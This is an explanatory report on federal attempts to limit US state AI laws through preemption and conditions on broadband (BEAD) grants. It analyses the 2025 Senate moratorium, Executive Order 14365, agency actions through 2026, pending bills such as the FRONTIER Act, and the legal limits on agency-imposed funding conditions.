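# Federal Funding Conditions on State AI Laws, and Competition Among States over AI Rules

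## State AI laws, federal grants, and the difference between a condition and an override

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and states have taken the lead in regulating AI in the United States. In 2025 alone, legislators in all 50 states introduced AI bills and 38 states enacted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The Trump administration regards the result as a patchwork that makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. On 11 December 2025, the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directs agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some federal grants, mainly broadband money, from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. A funding condition, which offers a state money to give up its law, differs in important ways from an override, which displaces the law without the state's consent.

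The disputed state laws serve different purposes. Some place duties on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws of this kind in California, New York and Illinois, which center on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks (developers' written plans for finding and containing severe risks). Colorado's 2024 act required businesses using high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The executive order singles out that act for criticism, though the state replaced it in May 2026 with a less demanding law based on notice. Other state laws regulate chatbots and protect children. Texas, for instance, requires companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system. Federal opposition is weakest toward child-safety laws, which would remain in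 force under the bill that the executive order asks White House staff to draft.

### Overriding a state law

In a hypothetical example, a state passes a statute modeled on the frontier laws. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and to report any serious incident to the state's attorney general within three days, and federal officials want to eliminate it.

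The most direct tool is preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law prevails where the two conflict. Congress could set a national reporting rule for AI developers and bar states from imposing a different one. The state's statute would not be repealed, but if the attorney general sued a developer for missing the three-day deadline, the developer would cite the federal act as a defense and win. Preemption applies whether or not the state consents or takes federal money.

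Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute, which lawyers call express preemption. A court can also infer preemption from a conflict between federal and state law. For example, federal law fixes the label on a generic drug, so a state cannot hold the manufacturer liable for failing to print a stronger warning. A court may also find that federal rules cover a whole field and leave no room for state law, as happened with the registration of foreign nationals. In the Supreme Court's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that all three work the same way: Congress imposes a restriction or confers a right on private actors, a state law conflicts with it, and the federal law prevails.

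The wording of a preemption clause can hide this. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 provided that no state shall enact or enforce any law relating to airlines' rates, routes or services. Alito's opinion treats that clause as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints, even though it reads like an order to state legislatures.

Preemption needs a source in federal law, either a statute or a regulation that an agency issues under a statute. The executive order is neither, as Ropes & Gray points out, so it has no preemptive force of its own. Someone also has to assert preemption in court. A company can raise it as a defense or sue the responsible state official before enforcement begins, and the United States can sue a state directly. Companies have to keep obeying the state law until a court rules against it. For a year, the main federal attempts to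 override state AI laws were the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) observed at the end of November that none of these is a statute.

A statute that does preempt state law must specify how much it displaces. Suppose Congress gives developers fifteen days to report an incident. If the federal rule is a ceiling, states cannot be stricter, so the imaginary state's three-day deadline is preempted. If the rule is a floor, the three-day deadline remains in force, and only a more lenient one, such as thirty days, would be preempted.

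Congress is considering both designs. In June 2026 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The two also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The bill would set a ceiling in those areas but leave much else alone, including generally applicable law, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and protections for minors. In November Trahan published an outline calling instead for "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. For a state such as California, the choice between a ceiling and a floor matters more than almost anything else in the bill.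 Broadband Breakfast points out that a floor would require someone to decide which of two differently built laws is "more protective".

### Commanding a state legislature

The Constitution does not allow Congress to order the state to repeal its reporting law, or to forbid states from passing one. Lawyers call such orders commandeering, and the rule against them dates from the Supreme Court's decision in *New York v. United States* (1992).

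The statute in that case contained both permitted and forbidden kinds of pressure. By the 1980s only three states (Nevada, South Carolina and Washington) had working disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, and 31 states risked having no assured outlet for theirs. In 1985 Congress gave the states without sites several reasons to arrange for disposal. States that met a series of deadlines received payments, funded by a surcharge on waste shipments. Those that missed the deadlines faced higher charges and eventually exclusion from the sites. A state that still could not provide for its waste by 1996 would have to take ownership of it on request, and would be liable for damages if it was slow to do so.

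The Court upheld the payments and the exclusion but struck down the last provision, which made a state either take ownership of the waste or regulate as Congress instructed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that Congress had no power to impose either requirement alone, so it could not make states choose between them. The payments were different because a state could decline them and keep handling waste in its own way.

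Five years later, in *Printz v. United States*, the Court applied the same principle to officials who carry out the law. Congress had required state and local law enforcement officers to run background checks on handgun buyers, and the Court held that it could not conscript them. *Murphy* applied the principle to prohibitions. A 1992 federal act made it unlawful for states to "authorize" sports gambling. New Jersey repealed part of its own ban, and the sports leagues sued. The act's defenders argued that it only prohibited state action and did not require any. Alito called that distinction empty. Congress cannot directly order state legislatures to pass a law or to refrain from passing one.

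Of the opinion's reasons, accountability bears most on grants. Voters know whom to blame when Congress regulates companies itself, but if Congress makes a state do the regulating, state officials take the blame for a decision they did not make. Alito adds that Congress weighs costs more carefully when it has to pay for its own programs.

A federal act that only barred state legislatures from passing AI incident-reporting laws, and gave developers no federal right or duty, would look a lot like the gambling statute. Its defenders would answer that it implicitly gives developers a right to be free of state rules, as the airline act did for airlines. It can be hard to tell a valid ceiling from an invalid command, and an AI statute with no federal rules of its own would be a close case. The Court also accepts an intermediate arrangement. Where Congress could regulate an activity directly, it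 may let each state choose between regulating to federal standards and having federal regulation take over, as it did in the federal surface-mining law.

### Buying what Congress may not command

The remaining tool is conditional spending. Congress offers states money on terms they may refuse, and those terms can concern the states' own laws. For example, Congress could offer grants to states that do not enforce their own AI reporting rules. A state that refused would lose only the money. Its three-day deadline would still bind every developer, and developers could not use the grant program as a defense.

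Congress can use funding conditions because the Supreme Court reads the power to spend more broadly than the power to regulate. The Constitution gives Congress a list of legislative powers and separately lets it tax and spend for the "general Welfare". James Madison thought this phrase referred only to the listed powers, so that Congress could spend only on matters it could also regulate, while Alexander Hamilton thought spending was an independent power. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding Conditions* (2021) recounts that the Court sided with Hamilton in *United States v. Butler* (1936), although it struck down the farm program at issue for intruding on powers reserved to the states. Congress's authority to attach conditions comes partly from its power to pass laws "necessary and proper" to carrying out its other powers, which lets it ensure that the money serves federal ends.

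Congress has freely attached conditions to federal funding. The Supreme Court has upheld conditions requiring universities to admit military recruiters on the same terms as other employers, libraries to install internet filters, and state employees on federally funded work to stay out of certain political campaigning.

The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole* reprints in abridged form. Congress had told the secretary of transportation to withhold a share of highway money from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol. South Dakota sold weak beer at 19 and stood to lose 5 percent of the funds from the highway programs concerned. It argued that the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, left drinking ages to the states. Chief Justice William Rehnquist declined to decide whether Congress could have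 set a national drinking age directly. It did not matter, he held, because Congress had offered "relatively mild encouragement" and left the decision with the states. His opinion gathers five limits on such offers:

1. The spending must serve the general welfare, a point on which courts defer heavily to Congress.
2. The condition must be unambiguous, so that a state accepts the money knowing what follows (the clear-notice rule).
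3. The condition must bear on the federal purpose of the grant (relatedness).
4. No other provision of the Constitution may bar the condition.
5. The pressure must not amount to compulsion (coercion).

Some accounts count four, because they treat the general welfare separately or mention coercion only as an afterthought.

The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* (2006) describes the decision as offering Congress a "seemingly easy way" around the limits on regulating states directly. If Congress can use money to get a legislature to do what it could not order it to do, the rule against such orders may not protect states much. The defense of funding conditions is that a state can refuse the money and keep its law, and that its voters can judge the decision if it accepts. That defense depends on the state being free to refuse and knowing what it is agreeing to.

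Congress wrote the drinking-age condition in *Dole* into a statute, whereas the executive order asks agencies to attach AI conditions to money that Congress had already provided for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service treats conditions from the executive branch as a separate problem, because Congress holds the power of the purse and agencies have only the authority it delegates to them. The AI conditions also penalize strict regulation, while the drinking-age condition set a minimum and let states be as strict about alcohol as they liked. A state may still regulate AI more than the federal government tolerates, but it loses federal money by doing so.

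The appeal of grants is also somewhat different from that in *Dole*, where there was real doubt that Congress could act directly. Congress can regulate AI developers under its power over interstate commerce and preempt state law in the process. It has so far declined to do so, and without such a statute the administration is turning to grant money.

### The broadband money

Federal grants to states come in two main kinds. In a formula grant, a rule in the statute determines each state's share from facts such as population or need. In a discretionary grant, an agency chooses among applicants, so it has some room to decide what it is looking for. An agency has less room with a formula grant because Congress has already decided how to divide the money. The executive order targets both kinds, but the largest identified sum comes from a formula program.

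That program is Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD). Congress created it in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without adequate service, many of them rural or poor. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, runs it. In *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, McGrail (2026) outlines how the money moves. He is a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and argues against the administration's use of the program, but his outline follows the statute.

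Each state's allocation depends on its share of the country's locations lacking broadband, with an adjustment for areas where building networks is expensive. To draw on the allocation, a state submits an initial proposal and then a final one. NTIA must decide whether the proposed spending is in the public interest, advances the purposes of the act and falls within the permitted uses. Those uses include building connections to unserved and underserved locations, connecting community institutions such as libraries, mapping and planning, wiring apartment buildings, and helping people get online. The head of NTIA may also allow other uses that he or she finds necessary to the program's goals. If a state doesn't use its full allocation in time, NTIA must redistribute the remainder among the other states by the same formula.

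In June 2025 NTIA dropped the program's preference for fiber-optic cable and various labor and climate requirements, opened the competition to satellite and fixed wireless companies, and made states choose their contractors again. It also withdrew its approval of spending on things like digital literacy classes. These changes left roughly $21 billion, about half of the program's money, beyond what states needed for their approved construction plans. The administration calls this money "non-deployment funds" or "remaining funds," and the executive order would deny it to states with onerous AI laws.

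### Two questions

One question is whether funding conditions of this kind can survive in court, given the limits in *Dole* and on what an agency may do without Congress. The other is how states behave when the federal government doesn't stop them from setting different rules. States adjust their rules in response to one another to attract or keep firms, investment and residents, which economists call regulatory competition. This competition may leave states with weaker rules than they would choose without it (a race to the bottom) or with better ones (a race to the top). Corporate chartering, environmental regulation and privacy law all offer evidence, and AI law is beginning to.

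How much competition among states over AI rules matters depends on whether the federal funding conditions are lawful. If the conditions work, the federal government sets the range within which states may differ, and states compete within that range. If courts strike down the conditions and Congress does not limit how strict state AI rules can be, the strength of American AI rules will depend much more on how states affect and learn from each other.

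## Attempts since 2025 to tie AI rules to federal money

The Senate introduced the idea of using broadband grants against state AI laws for a procedural reason. In the spring of 2025, Republicans were moving a large budget bill through Congress by reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of finding the 60 votes it normally needs to end debate. The House version would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without offering them anything in return or creating federal AI rules to replace theirs.

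The Senate's Byrd rule requires every provision of a reconciliation bill to relate directly to spending or revenue. Arnold and Bullock (2025), who write for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, explain in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that the ban could therefore survive only as a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, attached it to BEAD. His version gave the program another $500 million and required states to halt AI regulation to get a share.

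### The Senate's $500 million offer

The draft wrote the offer into the existing BEAD statute. Its effect depended on how three provisions fit together:

- Subsection (p) made compliance a condition for money obligated, meaning formally committed, on or after the date of enactment.
- Subsection (q), which the drafters called a "temporary pause", barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or otherwise regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.
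- A new clause in subsection (g) let the Commerce Department deobligate "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity" that was out of compliance.

Commerce had already committed all $42.45 billion of the program's money to the states, though no state had spent any of it. The clause in subsection (g) had no date limit and did not distinguish new grants from old ones. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that the clause plainly covered the entire sum. A state could accept a small share of the new money, later enforce an AI law without realizing that the ban applied to that law, and lose its entire broadband grant.

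Cruz denied that the draft threatened existing grants in this way. His office said that taking the new money was voluntary and that only states that took it could lose any BEAD funding (Neenan, 2025, *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*).

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, thought states could not avoid the AI condition by declining the new money. Her argument in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* relies on BEAD money being committed twice, first by Commerce to the states and then by the states to the internet providers that would build the networks. Only the first step had happened, and she read subsection (p) as covering the second step too. Her example was Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI. On her reading,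 Utah could not fund any provider until it certified that it would stop enforcing that law. Commerce could also take back the $317 million and award it again with the AI condition attached.

Bullock and Arnold agreed with Cruz that the ban bound only states that accepted new money, but they agreed with Cantwell that old money could also come under the AI condition. If Commerce withdrew an old grant for another reason, such as poor performance, any new award of that money would carry the condition. Even on Cruz's reading, states would have risked far more than they stood to gain, because the new money came to only 1.2 percent of the old. If Commerce had divided the new money among the states in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have put $317 million at risk to gain less than $4 million.

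The drafters then changed the deobligation clause, apparently because the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, asked them to. The new wording let Commerce take funds back from a noncompliant state "if obligated any funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)", the subsection that contained the new $500 million. Bullock (2025), in *The AI moratorium*, reads the change to mean that a state that turned down the new money could no longer lose its old grant over AI laws, so California and New York could have refused the money and kept regulating. If a state accepted and new risks from AI led it to change its mind years later, Commerce could still claw back its whole grant.

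Cantwell still objected, and by 30 June her office was arguing that the commerce secretary could combine the $500 million with the states' formula allocations and refuse to approve any state's broadband plan that left out that money. Cruz's office replied that she was "still wrong".

Subsection (q) was also worded like a flat prohibition, much as the preemption clause in the Airline Deregulation Act is, and courts have let private companies sue under that clause. Bullock and Arnold thought an AI company could probably do the same, or use the ban as a defense when a state sued it. A state that took the money would then have lost the use of its law, even if it later decided the law was worth more than the grant. The provision would have been partly a funding condition and partly an override of state law. Bullock and Arnold saw a Byrd rule violation here too, since lawsuits by outsiders are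 not a term of a grant. They proposed making the loss of the new BEAD money the only penalty.

The parliamentarian approved the provision on 27 June. By then its sponsors were bargaining for votes. They had cut the pause to five years, and Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed it, to exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Those laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The deal collapsed within a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the whole provision, including the proposed link between BEAD money and state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to strike it after the deal collapsed, so the margin overstates how many senators objected to the idea.

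### What the executive order directs

Five months later, the president tried to do something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls on Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs the administration to act against the most onerous state laws until one exists.

Section 4 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones. The order does not define the word. The secretary is to measure state laws against the policy in section 2, which is a single sentence about sustaining American dominance in AI through a minimally burdensome national framework. The evaluation must at least identify laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers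 or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

The administration had Colorado's 2024 act in mind for the first category, and it could try to apply the second to the reporting duties in the frontier laws. It is uncertain how far the administration intends to go. A draft that leaked in November 2025 criticized California's frontier law by name, but the final order does not mention it. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) took the omission as a small sign of restraint and lowered his estimate of the likelihood that the administration would target such laws from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

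Section 5(a) is the BEAD provision. It gave NTIA the same 90 days to issue a policy notice on who may receive the program's remaining money. The notice must make states with listed laws "ineligible for non-deployment funds, to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Several details of this wording matter:

- The trigger is having a law on Commerce's list, whether or not the state enforces it.
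- Nothing in the section tells a state how to become eligible again. Repeal would presumably be enough, but a promise not to enforce the law might not be.
- The final phrase limits the instruction. If federal law does not allow NTIA to exclude any state on this ground, the order does not require it to.
- The notice must also describe how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" threatens BEAD-funded networks and the growth of AI applications that use them. This is an attempt to supply the link between condition and grant that *Dole* requires.

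Section 5(b) covers every other agency, and its language is weaker. Agencies must assess their discretionary grant programs, in consultation with the president's special adviser on AI, and determine whether they may attach AI conditions. Unlike section 5(a), section 5(b) specifies what states would have to do. A state without an offending law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state with one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the money.

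It also covers more laws. A state could lose grants over any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, including one that the Justice Department has challenged but no judge has found invalid. It could also involve much more money. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. He expects that agencies won't be able to use most of those programs this way, because Congress did not design them with AI regulation in mind, but some statutes give agencies a great deal of freedom.

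Child-safety laws have less protection than the public discussion of the order suggested. The order exempts them in section 8, which covers only the bill that White House staff were to draft for Congress. Bullock points out that the exemption does not apply to the funding provisions or to the Justice Department's lawsuits. Agencies may well leave such laws alone for political reasons, but the order does not require them to.

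Under the Senate's final draft, a state could turn down new money and keep both its AI laws and its existing grant. Under section 5(a) of the order, states could instead lose money from allocations they already had, so there is no new offer to decline. The order also depends on whatever authority Congress had already given the agencies, whereas the moratorium would have been a statute.

### What the agencies have done

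Much of the order depends on Commerce's list, which NTIA needs to name the ineligible states. The Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on a national AI disclosure standard within 90 days after Commerce publishes the list. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026) attributes the task force's lack of lawsuits at that point partly to the order's sequence, in which Commerce first identifies the laws to challenge.

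Commerce missed the 11 March deadline for its list and had still not published one in late April. Meanwhile, in March, the White House released its national policy framework, the request for legislation that the order had called for. According to Fortune (2026), the framework urged Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's approach and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. In April the Justice Department joined a federal lawsuit over Colorado's act.

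The Federal Trade Commission was also supposed to explain by 11 March when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws on AI outputs. It released a proposed statement on 1 July, almost four months late by Tech Policy Press's count. In it, the FTC (2026) argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This argument is about preemption, and no grant depends on it. The FTC took public comments until the end of July.

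Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that the head of NTIA, Arielle Roth, faced questions about the funding condition at a House hearing on 30 June. She told Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship" but that there was "no final decision" on the policy notice, and would say only that the result would comply with the law. Matsui, who is co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the executive order, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

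NTIA issued a notice about the remaining money on 3 September 2026, and it appears to contain no AI condition. Lerman Senter (2026), a communications law firm, goes through the notice's requirements and lists no such condition. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that NTIA would still have to specify in later guidance which states would lose access to the money because of "onerous" AI laws. Commerce still appears not to have published its list, although there is little public evidence from the autumn.

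It is less clear whether agencies have acted on section 5(b). In mid-June Fortune found no indication that the White House had withheld money from any state under the order. But section 5(b) has no deadline and does not require agencies to publish their conclusions. Some may therefore have reviewed their grants without announcing it, and the first public sign could be a new clause in a grant agreement.

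### The remaining $21 billion

NTIA's delay has affected every state, including those with few or no AI laws. In December 2025, 164 state lawmakers wrote to Commerce asking it to pay their states' BEAD allocations in full. NTIA postponed its guidance in March 2026 and held listening sessions that spring on uses such as digital literacy and affordable devices. In June it promised an answer "this summer". It finished approving the states' construction plans in late August, leaving the $21 billion as the program's main unresolved issue.

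The September notice settled only part of how the money will be used. Some of it will pay for another round of construction, for homes and businesses that still lack service but were not on the list of eligible locations in 2025. Some of these locations were due to get service through other subsidy programs, but the provider later defaulted. For others, a provider had wrongly reported that it served the address, or federal maps had changed.

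The process is slow, taking about nine months. States have 30 days to review the locations and another seven to publish their revised lists. Providers, local governments and nonprofits then get 30 days to argue that a location already has service, and states have 30 more to rule on the challenges. NTIA caps what each state may spend, based on the number of locations and the average cost per location in its approved plan. Bidding then takes up to 90 days, and NTIA has another 90 to approve the results.

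How much money this will use is uncertain. The Advanced Communications Law & Policy Institute at New York Law School made an early estimate of 1.1 million locations and $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* reported the estimate with a warning that the figures could change significantly. If the estimate is about right, some $12 billion to $15 billion would be left for other purposes.

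The AI condition can probably apply only to that remainder, because the order makes states ineligible for "non-deployment funds" and the new round pays for deployment. NTIA could try to read the phrase more broadly, since the order uses it for money left over from the first round, but the September notice has given states a way to use some of that money before anyone has ruled on their AI laws. NTIA said it started with construction because most states were still finalizing agreements with the winners of the first round, and it wanted them to concentrate on universal coverage.

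On 4 September, the day after the notice, NTIA said that the rest of the guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On 30 September, Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, described a letter from six senators urging the agency to release it. Democrat Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Republican Susan Collins of Maine led the letter. The other signers were Republican Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, independent Angus King of Maine, and two Democrats.

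Republicans have their own reasons to want the money released. In March, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Collins asked NTIA for the extra construction round. When they got it, Fischer told Roll Call (*NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026) that she would also push for spending on precision agriculture. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who chairs the House subcommittee that questioned Roth, wants some of the money to upgrade 911 systems. Holding back the whole sum while Commerce works on its list therefore causes political problems within the president's party, even though these requests don't amount to opposition to the AI condition.

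NTIA sent states the lists of locations for the new round on 6 November (Neenan 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*), two months later than it had planned. Its timetable puts approval of the new projects around August 2027. California has accepted its main BEAD grant but disputes federal conditions that affect its rules on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve all customers. The program therefore already involves a conflict over state law unrelated to AI.

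### Bills in Congress

Congress has mostly returned to preemption. In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would prohibit states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists other provisions, including a voluntary federal testing program and a duty to disclose AI-related mass layoffs.

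Like the 2025 moratorium, the draft has a time limit, but it also imposes federal duties on developers, and a rich state could not avoid it by turning down federal money. The preemption clause drew the strongest criticism. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it displaced so much state law.

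In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill mainly requires independent audits and transparency reports. It replaced the three-year freeze with a narrower ceiling on state rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor.

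Trahan's November outline replaced a federal ceiling on state AI rules with a floor that states could exceed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes her revised bill as one of three major proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require of developers. Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model.

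The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three proposals has become law.

The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections makes a repeat of the 2025 moratorium attempt unlikely. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and could pass a budget bill without Democratic votes, which they will not be able to do from January 2027. A preemption bill will then need Democratic support, which should favor a floor, or at least a ceiling with substantial federal duties. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the start of January will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER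 Act and its rivals.

The election has less effect on the executive order. Democrats can hold hearings on the BEAD money and try to write limits into spending bills, but the president could veto a bill to repeal the order, like Matsui's, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. With the budget route closed, grant conditions become more attractive to the administration because agencies can impose them without a vote in Congress, though whether they may lawfully do so is a separate question.

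## Whether an agency may add a condition that Congress did not write

Matsui's objection at the June hearing, that Congress never tied broadband money to state AI laws, is also the main legal argument against section 5(a) of the executive order. It has three premises:

1. The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to spend federal money and to set the terms on which states receive it.
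2. An agency may therefore impose a funding condition only if a statute authorizes it to.
3. The BEAD statute does not authorize a condition about state AI laws.

If all three premises are true, NTIA cannot impose the condition, even if the pressure on states is mild and the agency announces its terms clearly. The administration has little room to dispute the first premise. It can qualify the second, but its case depends on rebutting the third.

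### Congress's control of the money

The federal government may not spend money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it, and a president who dislikes a grant program cannot shrink it on his own. In 1972 Congress provided billions of dollars for sewage works and told the Environmental Protection Agency to divide the money among the states. President Nixon ordered the agency to distribute less than half. In *Train v. City of New York* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not allow the agency to distribute less than the full amount.

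The closest precedent on executive orders is *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A 2017 order made "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their help with federal immigration enforcement, ineligible for federal grants. The court held 2–1 that the president had violated the separation of powers because Congress had not authorized him to withhold the money. The government argued that the order directed agencies to act only as far as the law allowed, but the majority held that this wording could not make an order lawful when its purpose was to withhold grants.

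The AI order has a similar phrase, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which may not protect it in court any better than the 2017 order's phrase did. But the 2017 order covered federal grants in general, while section 5(a) names one program and cites the provisions that supposedly give NTIA its authority, so a court would have to look at those provisions.

Agencies constantly set terms that Congress did not spell out, and Congress can delegate that power in broad language. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court allowed the health department to require hospitals and nursing homes that take Medicare and Medicaid money to vaccinate their staff against Covid. No statute mentioned such a requirement, but Congress had let the department set conditions it found necessary for patients' health and safety, and five justices thought vaccination plainly fit. States therefore can't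 rely only on the BEAD statute's silence about AI. They also have to show that its general language doesn't authorize an AI condition.

### What the BEAD statute allows

Section 1702(c) of title 47 of the U.S. Code, under *Grants for broadband deployment*, divides the money in three steps, none of which depends on a state's laws. Ten percent of the $42.45 billion goes to areas where building is expensive, according to each state's share of the unserved locations in those areas. Each state then gets a minimum of $100 million, and four small territories split another $100 million. The rest, about $33 billion before administrative costs, is divided according to each state's share of all unserved locations in the country. A state with 3 percent of them was due about $1 billion from this last pool.

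Subsection (c) also requires unused money to be redistributed by the same formula among the other states with approved final proposals. All the states now have one, although Roll Call reported in September that California's and Illinois's still needed clearance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency. A state with strict AI laws would therefore qualify for a share of whatever other states gave up. If a state fails to apply, or NTIA doesn't approve its application in time, its cities and counties may apply in its place before the money goes elsewhere. Congress was trying to keep the money available to a state's residents even when the state government fell short, and excluding a state over its AI laws would make the money unavailable to them.

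The administration relies mainly on subsection (e), which gives NTIA the power to approve spending plans. The subsection's "public interest" test is very broad, but McGrail argues that the two tests beside it, on the act's purposes and the permitted uses, narrow it. All three tests concern "the use of funds proposed", so on this reading NTIA may reject a plan that costs too much or misses unserved homes, but may not deny a state its share altogether. Otherwise, a general approval power would override the specific formula that sets each state's share.

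Other details support his reading. The "purposes of this Act" are those of the infrastructure law's broadband division, not of federal technology policy in general. NTIA must also let a state resubmit a rejected proposal, which makes sense if the defect is in the plan, but a state cannot fix an objectionable AI law by rewriting its broadband budget.

Once NTIA approves a final proposal, it "shall make available" the remainder of the state's allocation. States can argue that NTIA has owed them the remaining $21 billion since it finished its approvals in August. The administration would likely answer that NTIA approved only construction plans and may review any other use separately. That answer has some force, because the tests apply to proposed uses and many states have not yet proposed any for this money. But the statute allows each state only one final proposal, plus corrections, so it is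 not obvious what would authorize a second full review.

The catch-all at the end of subsection (f), which lets the head of NTIA allow other necessary uses, doesn't obviously help the administration either. Courts usually read such a phrase in light of the items before it, which here all concern getting people connected. The catch-all also expands what states may buy with the money, and a state's AI law isn't a purchase. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) went further in a March letter, telling NTIA that Congress had deliberately given states flexibility and that the agency could not limit it. That seems too strong, since NTIA must approve each use, but approving uses is very different from judging a state's unrelated laws.

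Congress did write some conditions that bear on how states govern. A state may not exclude local governments or cooperatives from competing for the money, even if it opposes public broadband. It must also choose builders able to comply with all applicable federal, state and local laws, which implies that state law stays in force. Subsection (g) lets NTIA deobligate a grant if the state breaks the rules for choosing builders, performs poorly, or spends wastefully or fraudulently. The Senate's 2025 moratorium would have added AI regulation to those grounds. States will argue that the amendment would have been unnecessary if NTIA already had that power. But courts give failed bills little weight, and the drafters may only have wanted certainty.

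### AI as a source of demand for broadband

The administration's best argument is that a state's AI policy affects whether spending more broadband money there is in the public interest. A network is of little use without customers, and AI applications give people a reason to buy fast connections. If state laws hold those applications back, fewer households subscribe, and federally funded networks do less good and struggle to cover their costs.

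The statute supports the argument more than critics tend to admit. It lets states spend money on broadband adoption and affordable devices, which shows that Congress cared about demand as well as construction. Congress also gave priority to networks that can grow to meet "evolving connectivity needs" and support 5G and "other advanced services". AI is a reasonable example of what Congress had in mind.

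The argument sets no limit on the conditions NTIA could add. McGrail notes that blockchain applications also use the internet, so by the same reasoning NTIA could withhold money from states that regulate cryptocurrency strictly. The same goes for state laws on video streaming, online gambling or telemedicine. In June 2025 a federal judge made a similar objection to immigration conditions on transportation grants, writing that the government's position would let the executive attach "any conditions it chose" to money from Congress (quoted in Reason, 2025).

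The factual link between state AI laws and broadband is also weak. Bullock finds it hard to imagine how a transparency requirement for AI companies could significantly affect an internet provider's ability to build a network. A frontier AI law that makes a few large developers publish safety frameworks is also unlikely to change how many rural households want broadband. Withholding the money might well reduce demand more, because some of it would otherwise pay for devices and training that help people get online.

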